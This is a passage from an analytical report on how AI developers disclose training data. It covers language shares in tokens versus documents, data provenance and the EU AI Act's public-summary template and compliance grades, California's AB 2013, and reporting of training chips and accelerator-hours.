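The mix can also change during a run. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI describes a training run of 1 trillion tokens. Multilingual text made up 5% of the first 650 billion tokens, 10% of the next 250 billion and 20% of the last 100 billion. Its share of the whole run was 7.75%, or 77.5 billion tokens, so using the last stage's 20% for the whole run would give a figure more than two and a half times too high.

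### Documents, bytes and tokens

A language whose documents are longer than average has a larger share of the tokens than of the documents. If dᵢ is a language's share of documents and Lᵢ is the average number of tokens in each of its documents, then:

token share of language *i* = dᵢLᵢ / (d₁L₁ + d₂L₂ + … + dₙLₙ)

Developers who publish document shares usually leave out L. DatologyAI reports both document and token counts for 13 languages in FineWeb2, the public collection of non-English web pages that Apertus also used. It counted the tokens with Meta's Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The shares below are each language's share of the 13 languages' combined documents or tokens.

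| Language | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 19.7% | 27.0% | 1,437 |
| German | 14.0% | 11.0% | 821 |
| Vietnamese | 1.7% | 1.3% | 782 |
| Hindi | 0.62% | 0.68% | 1,136 |
| Bengali | 0.43% | 1.04% | 2,546 |

Bengali has fewer documents than Hindi but half as many tokens again.

In post-training data, the share of examples can also differ from the share of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 3.0% of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning were multilingual. These were shorter than average, so they contained only 1.9% of the tokens. In the data that compares better and worse answers, multilingual examples were longer than average, so they made up 5.2% of the comparisons but about 6.5% of the tokens.

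Byte counts are hard to compare across languages because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for a plain English letter, two for a Russian letter and three for a Hindi character. The word for "water" takes five bytes in English, eight in Russian (вода) and twelve in Hindi (पानी). BLOOM's 24.6 gigabytes of Hindi therefore contain roughly 8 to 10 billion characters, about as many as 8 to 10 gigabytes of English.

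Document length can distort a language mix even when the developer controls the mix. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, describes a small training set of 5 million documents. Its builders weighted each language by the number of characters in the source data, then drew whole documents according to those weights. Long documents raised a language's share twice, first by increasing its weight and then by adding more text with each draw. Russian made up 54.2% of the multilingual bytes in the training set, compared with 11.8% in the source.

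The language criterion in the Stanford transparency index requires shares of documents, so a developer could meet it without disclosing the number of tokens in each language. Developers must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data and explain how they identified the languages, and they may include an "unknown" category. Only two of Islam and Zaman's 41 releases met the criterion. The 1% cutoff also excludes most of the languages whose speakers need the information. For Llama 2, it would leave only English and "unknown". The EU's template for public summaries of training data also has a language field.

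### Why some languages need more tokens

A table of token counts doesn't show how much content a model saw in each language, because the same content can take more tokens in one language than in another. Tokenizers give long tokens to letter sequences that were common in the text used to build them, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a language rarer in that text may be split into several. Scripts that use more bytes per character can also need more tokens. A tokenizer with no merges for Hindi would cut पानी into twelve tokens, one per byte.

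The Llama 3.1 tokenizer may explain part of the gap between Bengali and Hindi in the table above. Meta lists Hindi as a supported language of Llama 3.1 but not Bengali, and it added 28,000 tokens to the vocabulary for selected non-English languages. If few of them were Bengali, the tokenizer would cut Bengali into smaller pieces. But FineWeb2's Bengali pages may also be longer, and the two explanations can't be separated because the documents in each language are different.

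A fair comparison of how many tokens each language needs uses translations of the same sentences. Apertus's developers compared four tokenizers on such translations in 55 languages. They summarized the differences between languages with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A score of zero would mean that every language needed the same number of tokens. Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer scored lower than those of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, which is partly why the developers adapted it for Apertus.

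Token shares are misleading for comparing languages because some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. If one language needs twice as many tokens as another, equal token shares give it half as much content. Text in that language also reaches a model's length limit twice as fast.

### Two worked examples

**German in Llama 2.** Meta gives a German share of 0.17% and a total of 2 trillion tokens, which implies 3.4 billion German tokens. The percentage is apparently of documents, so this assumes that German documents were of average length in tokens. If they were half or twice the average, the result would be 1.7 or 6.8 billion. The German in the "unknown" category would add to the result, and extra sampling of factual sources could raise or lower it. The documentation therefore supports an estimate of about "a few billion tokens" and little more precision. The same calculation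 for the German that BigScience collected by accident gives about 0.8 billion of BLOOM's 366 billion pretraining tokens. Llama 2 was probably trained on several times as much German as BLOOM, even though its published share is lower.

If the 8% multilingual share applies to all 15.6 trillion of Llama 3.1's training tokens, the model was trained on about 1.25 trillion multilingual tokens. No single language could account for all of them, since Meta supports seven languages besides English. An even split among those seven would give each about 178 billion tokens. But Meta said the original Llama 3's non-English data covered more than 30 languages, and an even split among 30 would give each about 42 billion.

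An even split is also unlikely. If Meta had kept FineWeb2's proportions for the 13 languages DatologyAI counted, Russian would have about 340 billion tokens and Hindi about 8 billion. Plausible figures for Hindi, a language Meta officially supports, therefore differ by a factor of about 20. The upper limit is also uncertain, because Meta lists multilingual text, mathematics and code as types of content and doesn't say whether it counted a mathematics page written in German as mathematics or as multilingual text.

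### Whether language share predicts performance

Developers often assume that a model will be better in languages that make up more of its training data. Meta warned that Llama 2 might be unsuitable for languages other than English because most of its data was in English. Some experiments support this assumption. According to DatologyAI's review of earlier research, a 2025 study by He and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text in a language family depended mainly on that family's share of the training data, and that the shares of other families had little effect.

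*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* cites Russian as a counterexample to the idea that a language's share of the data predicts how well models perform in it. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, but models scored about 10 points lower in it than in English. This is weak evidence, because Russian has only 6.5% of Common Crawl's pages, less than a sixth of English's share, so we would expect a lower score if share did predict performance. A language's share of the web also doesn't show how much of it a particular developer used.

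DatologyAI's own experiments are more informative because they hold the language shares constant, so the improvements they found come from data quality. The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. It compared public web data with versions it had processed further, using filtering and some synthetic rewriting. Processing only the English half raised average scores in the other language by 3.9% over models trained on the public data. Scores rose in every language except Bengali, and Spanish, French and German gained more than Hindi and Arabic. Processing both halves, with methods adapted to each language, raised scores by 16.9%.

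Translated data showed a similar pattern in Hindi, Bengali and Arabic. Translations of random English pages barely helped, while translations of high-quality pages raised scores by 5.1%.

A larger test of the approach used 1 trillion training tokens, of which 7.75% were multilingual, an average of about 6 billion for each of the 13 languages. The models matched strong open-weight models on multilingual tests with between a tenth and a quarter of the training computation. Their multilingual share was also smaller than that of SmolLM3 (12%) or Liquid AI's LFM models (20%). DatologyAI has a commercial interest in showing that curation works, and its models differ from other developers' models in many ways besides language share. The bilingual experiments avoid the second problem, but they don't vary the language share.

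Adding more text in a language can make a model worse if the text is poor. Ling's developers found that lower-quality data in Slavic and some other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could considerably reduce scores on English and Chinese tests. Romance and Germanic data had a smaller negative effect.

A very small share of training data in a language is a reasonable warning that a model may be weak in it. But if one developer reports 1% German and another 3%, the difference in data quality could easily matter more than the difference in share, and the models' total token counts and tokenizers may differ too. Incomplete documentation also makes it harder to study the relationship between training data and performance in a language. When DatologyAI plotted scores against the number of training tokens in each language, it could include only models whose token counts for that language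 it could reasonably estimate.

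## Data provenance and the EU's public summaries

Data provenance covers where the training text came from, how the developer obtained it and what the developer did to it before training. A language breakdown can show how much German went into a model, but not whether it came from newspapers, court records or pirated novels. Developers have usually chosen how much provenance information to disclose. The EU began requiring a public summary in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026.

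### From a vague phrase to a full download

Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama models lists seven sources and each one's share of the training data. The token counts below were calculated by multiplying those shares by the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train the 65-billion-parameter model, and they include repeats.

| Source | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 67.0% | 938 billion |
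| C4 (a cleaned version of Common Crawl) | 15.0% | 210 billion |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 63 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 63 billion |
| Books | 4.5% | 63 billion |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 35 billion |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.0% | 28 billion |

Outsiders can check much of this. Common Crawl publishes an index of the web addresses in each snapshot, so a publisher can look up its own pages. Meta filtered the snapshots before training, so a match shows only that it could have used a page. The books came from Project Gutenberg, which holds works out of copyright, and Books3, a collection of pirated books. Three authors who sued Meta over Llama in July 2023 cited Meta's description of its book sources in their complaint.

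Broad categories reveal much less. Llama 3.1's breakdown into four content types shows that about one token in six was code, but not who wrote the code. The model card's description, "publicly available online data", excludes little besides private messages.

Anyone can download the training text of OLMo 3 and Apertus. To check whether it contains a test question, a researcher can split the question into runs of several words and search for each run. A match is good evidence that the model was trained on the question. Finding no match is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the data may contain a paraphrase or a translation. The same method can find someone's email address or a passage from a novel. The main obstacle is the size of the data, as OLMo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take up roughly 25 terabytes as plain text.

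| What the developer discloses | Copyright | Personal data | Overlap with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Publicly available data" | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |
| Broad categories (Llama 3.1) | Types of work at most | Only the developer's account of its filters | Nothing to check |
| Named sources with shares (Llama 1) | Whether a source contains a work | Whether a source contains a person's page | Whether a source contains the test |
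| Released text (OLMo 3, Apertus) | Search for the work itself | Search for a name or address | Search for the questions |

### Why developers withhold their sources

Competition is one reason developers withhold information about their training data. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), by the think tank Open Future, notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, and attributes the growing secrecy to companies seeking an edge over rivals. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, makes a similar point about synthetic data, which developers often extract from other companies' models.

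A common reply is that a list of sources would help competitors very little, because so many developers use the same ones, such as Common Crawl and GitHub. The proportions, filters and order of training are more valuable, and a developer can keep those secret while naming its sources. This reply is weaker for an unusual source, such as an archive that only one company has thought to buy.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that copyright litigation has also given AI companies an incentive to be opaque. The Llama 1 case suggests why, since Meta's paper helped the plaintiffs bring their claim. But secrecy can prevent a rights holder from bringing even a good claim.

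A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows the difficulty. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU court several questions, two of them about training. In a non-binding opinion in November 2026, an adviser to the court recommended treating those two as hypothetical (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). One ground is that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The other is that training is not legally an "online use" of a press publication, which better disclosure would not have changed.

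### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model, which the Act calls a "provider", to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued in July 2025.

The duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. For models already on the EU market when the duty began, providers have until 2 August 2027, which gives Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba more time for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

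The Act excuses many developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators, but the European Commission states that they must still publish the summary. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, this is because publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. For example, someone who downloads DeepSeek-V4's weights cannot tell from them which sources it was trained on.

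The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment. The table shows the main fields for a text model.

| Field | What the developer must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The exact figure |
| Languages | A description, focusing on the EU's official languages | Each language's share |
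| Public datasets | Names of large ones, with links | Names of smaller ones, and all shares |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for what type of content | Who granted them |
| Other private datasets | Names the public already knows, and a general description of the rest | Other names |
| Its own web crawling | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains | Other domains and individual pages |
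| User data | Whether it used chats or data from its other products, and which products | The amount |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models produced it | The amount |
| Processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Details of its methods |

The size bands are so wide that BLOOM's 379 billion tokens and A.X K2's 8.2 trillion, about 22 times as many, would both fall in the middle one. Under the template, developers also report the dataset's size after processing and before training, so repeated passes don't count. A developer that trained twice on 8 trillion tokens would process 16 trillion and still tick the middle band. An official could not estimate training compute from that answer.

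Open Future had proposed exact figures. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group says its categories of data source appear in the template but argues that the Commission "watered down" the detail. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". The Commission defends the template by saying that the law requires only a summary and that the exact mix would reveal how a company curates its data.

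The rule on public datasets also allows developers to leave important datasets unnamed. They have to name only large ones, defined as those that exceed 3% of all the public data of that type that the developer used. With 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff would be 300 billion. Llama 1's books came to 63 billion tokens even with repeats, so a developer could use a book collection of that size without naming it. The developer would still have to describe its smaller datasets in general terms, and the template suggests mentioning copyrighted content, so an author might learn that the data included books but not which ones.

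The disclosure rules for web pages depend on who collected them. A developer that runs its own crawler must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list would probably include a newspaper with a large archive but not a novelist's personal site. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted site.

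Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that gets all its web text there has no domains to list. Outsiders can still look up pages in Common Crawl's index if they know which snapshots the developer used.

In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists joined media and creative groups in criticising the final template, after repeatedly calling for more detailed disclosure.

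### The Apertus 1.5 summary

The Swiss developers of Apertus publish their data, so their summary shows how much the form conveys when a developer is open. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus 1.5, each as a base model and as an assistant. For the amount of text, the institute ticked the highest band and voluntarily gave a figure of 17 trillion tokens.

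That figure matches the model card's total for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the card gives 19 trillion for the smaller one. The two figures may also measure different things. The template has a field for the size of the text dataset and lists images and audio separately, while the card's totals count tokens processed and include the multimodal data added in the update. A reader can't tell from the summary whether the match at 17 trillion is a coincidence.

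The list of large public datasets is much more useful. It covers 18 datasets, six each for text, audio and images, and gives a licence for each. Because the datasets are named, outsiders can check them for possible mistakes. The Swiss National AI Institute says it excluded data under "sharealike" licences, which require people who adapt a work to share the result on the same terms, but its entry for People's Speech, an audio dataset, lists such a licence among the terms. The institute says it used only the compliant parts of two other datasets with mixed licences, but it doesn't say this about People's Speech. There may be a simple explanation.

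To handle website owners' objections, the institute says it listed the sites that were blocking common AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed their pages, including from older crawls going back to 2013. It used the same list when it updated its pretraining data, which runs to April 2026. A site that first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 would therefore not be on the list, though the institute says it generally respects standard opt-outs.

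Some answers are incomplete. The entry for crawlers is "yes", but the summary gives no crawler names, dates or domains. Other organisations compiled the large datasets it lists, so it is unclear what the institute crawled itself. The entry for synthetic data is also "yes", but the summary does not name the models that produced the data. The entry for model dependencies is "N/A", although Apertus 1.5 builds on Apertus 1's 15 trillion tokens of training.

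The language field gives "more than 1000 languages", or 1,782 combinations of language and script, but not each language's share of the data. Under the template, providers should pay particular attention to the EU's official languages, but the answer doesn't name any. It states that the amount of text in each language reflects how common that language is on the web. A reader could therefore use public counts for FineWeb2, the main multilingual source, to estimate whether the data has more Polish than Hungarian, although the institute's own filtering may have changed the balance.

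The same method can't show how much of the whole dataset is Polish, because FineWeb2 contains no English. The English comes from other datasets, and the developers decided how much of each to use. Readers have to work out the figure from the technical reports or count the released data. The summary for one of the most open models available is therefore less informative about languages than Meta's table for Llama 2, which at least gave a percentage for German.

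### How well providers have complied

The most detailed check on these summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) splits the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. One person scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second person checks the scores.

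The researchers gave each question a weight from 1 to 25 according to its importance. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives an example with two questions, weighted 25 and 1. A provider that answered only the second would get 1 point out of 26, or about 4%. The answers produce two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). An A+ requires at least 95%, a C at least 50% and a D at least 25%.

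By January 2026 the researchers had found only four summaries, for Apertus, SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria. They also graded a Microsoft document for Phi-4 that had a similar layout but did not mention the Act.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
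| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Phi-4 scored low, but Microsoft released it before August 2025 and so has until August 2027 to publish a summary. Bria's high scores partly reflect how little the template requires for licensed data. The method leaves out questions that don't apply, so a company that licenses everything can score well while disclosing few details. The researchers also assume that answers are correct unless something in the document contradicts them. The grades therefore measure how well a provider filled in the form, and a provider can earn an A+ without reporting language shares, because the form has no question about them.

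None of the largest AI companies had published a summary by then. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. It seems unlikely that the form was too difficult, since the four providers that had completed it all had small or open-source models, as the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) points out. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March article in Tech Policy Press, argued that well-funded labs "should certainly be able to do it as well".

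Some companies were instead publishing a paragraph or two in their model documentation. Open Future criticised this in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, quoting the Gemini 3 Pro model card, which lists general kinds of data such as synthetic data and material from Google's workforce.

Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the AI Accountability Lab's count from 7 August 2026. The lab's undated page *GPAI Training Transparency*, which was online in early December, gives a later count.

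| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to be missing one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4, plus the Phi-4 document | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Both numbers roughly doubled, partly because companies kept releasing models. The lab calls its analysis of missing summaries preliminary, and its list of them is probably too short. In August it had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among those without one. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since appeared in the list of published summaries. Neither list includes Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi, Huawei or OLMo 3.

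More summaries have been published, but many are of poor quality. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by December, 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness and 27 got a D+ or worse. The grades below are for some of the models discussed earlier.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1 | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 | B | C+ |
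| Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| gpt-oss | No summary found | No summary found |

Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a good summary of its training data. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4 got a lower transparency grade than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose weights are not public. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, three days after the duty to publish summaries began, so the later deadline for older models doesn't apply to it.

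The lab's August review found the same faults repeatedly. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders could not tell which snapshots to search. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Mistral did not give the name of its crawler, which website owners need to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did. Some summaries were also hard to find, including OpenAI's, which was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

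The AI Office can order corrections, but it won't check whether a developer used a particular book or article. The AI Accountability Lab cites Euractiv's reporting that the office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement. The Commission also sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

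### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians, so many models that have until 2027 under the EU rules already need documentation in California. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve points. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the developer got and cleaned them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also give the number of data points, for which a general range is enough, but none of the twelve points covers the languages in the data.

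Early statements under California's law have been vague. OpenAI's statement, as Orr describes it, lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from others, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. California also provides no standard form, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare companies or point to a question that one of them skipped.

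xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that the disclosures would reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and that they amount to compelled speech in violation of the First. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

Some supporters of transparency doubt that more detailed lists would be enough. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare the rules to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Orr objects that a list of contents doesn't explain why a developer chose them. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers prioritise pages. Research suggests that such priorities can favour older, well-linked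 sites in English. The EU template covers whether a crawler respects paywalls and opt-outs, but not how it prioritises pages.

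## Accelerators and training hours

Outsiders use figures for chips and training hours to estimate cost, energy use and computation, and governments use them to judge which countries' chips a developer depends on. A figure such as "2 million GPU-hours" is useful for these purposes only if the reader also knows which chip the developer used and what work the hours include.

### What a full hardware disclosure contains

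A full disclosure has six items. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers nearly all of them.

| Item | Why readers need it | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Determines top speed and power use | NVIDIA H800 |
| Number of chips | Gives the hours when multiplied by running time | 2,048 |
| Accelerator-hours | Measures the total chip time | 2.788 million |
| Calendar time | Allows a check on the hours | Under two months for pretraining |
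| Numeric precision | Changes the chip's top speed | FP8 for most of the heavy arithmetic |
| Compute provider | Affects price, electricity source and location | DeepSeek's own cluster, location not given |

Numeric precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. In theory, the 8-bit format FP8 doubles the speed of the 16-bit format BF16, at some risk to accuracy. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the error with BF16.

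If a developer publishes several of these items, readers can check them against each other. Dividing DeepSeek's 2.664 million pretraining hours by 2,048 chips gives 54 days, which agrees with the reported "less than two months". *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 2,000 GPU-hours for a long-document stage that took about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, but 512 GPUs running for all 20 hours would use 10,240 GPU-hours. Perhaps most of the GPUs ran for only part of the time.

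When developers leave out the training hours, outsiders have to estimate them from other disclosed details. *Puro-2B* (2026) does this for MobileLLM, a series of small models, using training phases that lasted 10 to 14 days in total. It estimates 30,720 to 43,008 chip-hours, which implies 128 chips. The upper figure is 40% above the lower one only because the developers rounded to whole days.

### Why hours need a chip model

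An hour on a fast chip can do more work than an hour on a slow one. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports training the same weather-forecasting model on four A100s and then on four H100s, a newer NVIDIA chip. The job took 560 GPU-hours on the A100s and 421 on the H100s. Energy use was almost the same, at 121 and 116 kilowatt-hours.

Advertised speeds would have been a poor way to convert between A100 and H100 hours. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in language-model training, the H100's top speed is about three times the A100's, but the job here took only 25% fewer hours on the H100. GPU-hours also depend on cluster size. When the researchers spread the job over 16 H100s instead of four, the total rose from 421 to 516 GPU-hours, presumably because each chip did less work between exchanges of data.

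### Final runs, failed runs and experiments

Developers usually report the hours for the run that produced the released model. Before that run, they train smaller models to test the design and data. Some of these tests are ablations, which change or remove one component to see what difference it makes. Developers may also abandon runs that go wrong. DeepSeek states that its figure excludes earlier research and ablations.

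Some reports show how much of a project's computing a figure for training hours can leave out. *Pythia* (2023) reports 136,070 A100-hours for training one model at each of the suite's eight sizes. The researchers trained two versions of every model and then had to retrain both sets, so the paper's models took four times as long, 544,280 hours in all. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues report about 2 million logged hours on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines a GPU with a conventional processor. The whole project had an allocation of 9 million hours.

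Research used a smaller share of the energy for Noor, an Arabic model. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* reports 10.7 megawatt-hours for early research and development and 41.6 for training the four main models. Because this share varies between projects, no standard multiplier can convert the energy use of a final run into that of a whole project.

A single training run can have more than one GPU-hour total. *Apertus* gives about 6 million GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model's main run, but calls this an underestimate because it omits failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers estimate that a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

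The Allen Institute for AI avoided some of these omissions by reporting elapsed time. Ettinger and colleagues count about 56 days on 1,024 H100s from the start of training to the evaluation of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. That includes repeated post-training runs with different settings and at least a day lost to instability. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. The original figure doesn't include these additional 113,000 or so GPU-hours.

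Post-training's share of total training time also varies widely between models. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, or 0.2%. That figure presumably excludes the hours spent making the R1 reasoning model that DeepSeek used to improve V3 at this stage.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists training hours for each stage, totaling about 53,000. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning account for a third. That share is high partly because the developers appear to have started from an existing model, whose own training isn't in the total. The list also excludes discarded runs, retries, ablations and the computation used to translate training data.

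### What the models disclose

The table uses the developers' own figures, except for two totals calculated from them.

| Model | Chip | Accelerator-hours | Scope and other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | H100 | 30.84 million | Up to 16,384 chips; unclear whether post-training is included |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 | 2.788 million | 2,048 chips; final run only, split by stage |
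| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | H100 | 2.1 million | No chip count, dates or provider |
| Apertus 1 70B (2025) | GH200 | About 6 million | 2,048 to 4,096 chips; excludes failures and downtime |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | H100 | 1.38 million (calculated) | 1,024 chips for about 56 days, including post-training |
| EngGPT2 (March 2026) | A100 for pretraining | About 250,000 | Split by stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Not named | None | No chip count or training time |
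| Puro-2B (August 2026) | RTX 5090 | About 22,500 | Measured training time |
| Indic-first model (October 2026) | H200 | About 53,000 (calculated) | Stages leading to the released model |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | GH200 | About 2 million | Logged hours; 9 million allocated to the project |

OpenAI gives the gpt-oss-120b figure under "Pretraining", which suggests that it excludes the later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI describes it as the hours the "training run" needed "to complete", so it could cover all of the training. For gpt-oss-20b, the model card gives only "almost 10x fewer" hours, which implies a little over 210,000.

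In the table, the late-2026 releases with the most detail come from smaller or publicly funded projects. DeepSeek-V4 is far larger than any of them, and its report describes the training software at length but does not name the chips that ran it.

### The Hugging Face audit

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, tried to measure how common such gaps are. In early May 2026 they searched the model card, GitHub repository and any linked research paper of each of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for signs of which chip it was trained on. They found no usable sign for more than 40% of the models. NVIDIA was by far the most common chip maker identified, at 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. They don't explain why this total is 3,876 rather than 4,000.

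These exact counts are less reliable than they look. The audit's software searches for terms associated with each chip maker, and a strong match can end the search. If the evidence is weaker, the software uses a language model to decide. One of the strong terms is CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which developers use both to train models and to run them. If a developer trained a model on Google's TPUs and then added instructions for running it on an NVIDIA card, the audit could count it as trained on NVIDIA hardware.

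Other terms on the list have even less to do with training. OpenVINO is Intel's software for running finished models, and Core ML is Apple's equivalent for its own devices. Inferentia is an Amazon chip designed for running models, and Snapdragon is a line of phone processors.

A keyword search of *DeepSeek-V4* would find two chip makers, Nvidia and Huawei, but neither mention identifies the chips that trained the model. The report mentions Nvidia's CUDA because DeepSeek published a CUDA version of one of its programs, and Huawei's Ascend because DeepSeek tested the same technique on both companies' chips. The speedups it reports are for running models rather than training them.

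Third-party documents can mislead readers in the same way. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller V4 model on AMD accelerators, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes another team's post-training of V4 models on Ascend machines. Neither is evidence of how DeepSeek trained the V4 models.

These false matches would make disclosure look more common than it is, and would probably inflate NVIDIA's share. The audit could also undercount disclosure by missing chips that a developer named only in a blog post. Ríos and colleagues note that some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. They give no error rate for the classifier, but they have published its code and results, so someone could check a random sample of a few hundred models by hand. Without such a check, the audit is good evidence that many popular models lack a clear hardware statement, but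 weak evidence of NVIDIA's exact share.

The sample also says little about the largest models. Popular downloads include many small models, and the audit gives each one equal weight.

Ríos and colleagues also argue that hardware disclosure matters because a model's behaviour depends on the chips running it. They cite tests by Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from Zhipu, scored from about 0% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on which company hosted it.

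This is a reason to disclose the serving hardware, the chips that run the finished model. All the hosts offered the same trained model, so the chips that trained it can't explain the difference. It also isn't clear how much the serving chips contributed. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score near zero suggests the answers were cut off, missing or in a format the test couldn't parse.

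The evidence is better for a smaller effect caused by rounding. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results round differently, and these differences can build up over a long answer. The audit cites a study that found accuracy varying by up to 9%, partly because of the serving hardware. It also cites research that found a model can perform worse when it is served on a different platform from the one it was trained on, which is a more direct reason to name the training chip.

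### Export controls and supply dependence

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. To judge whether the restrictions work, officials need to know which chips Chinese developers train on and how many. DeepSeek reported training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under an earlier set of rules. This disclosure showed that a developer could train a strong model on hardware designed to comply with those rules.

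*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue that export controls cannot completely stop a country from developing models close to the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, compared with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which the paper judges to be no better. The paper credits better algorithms for the difference.

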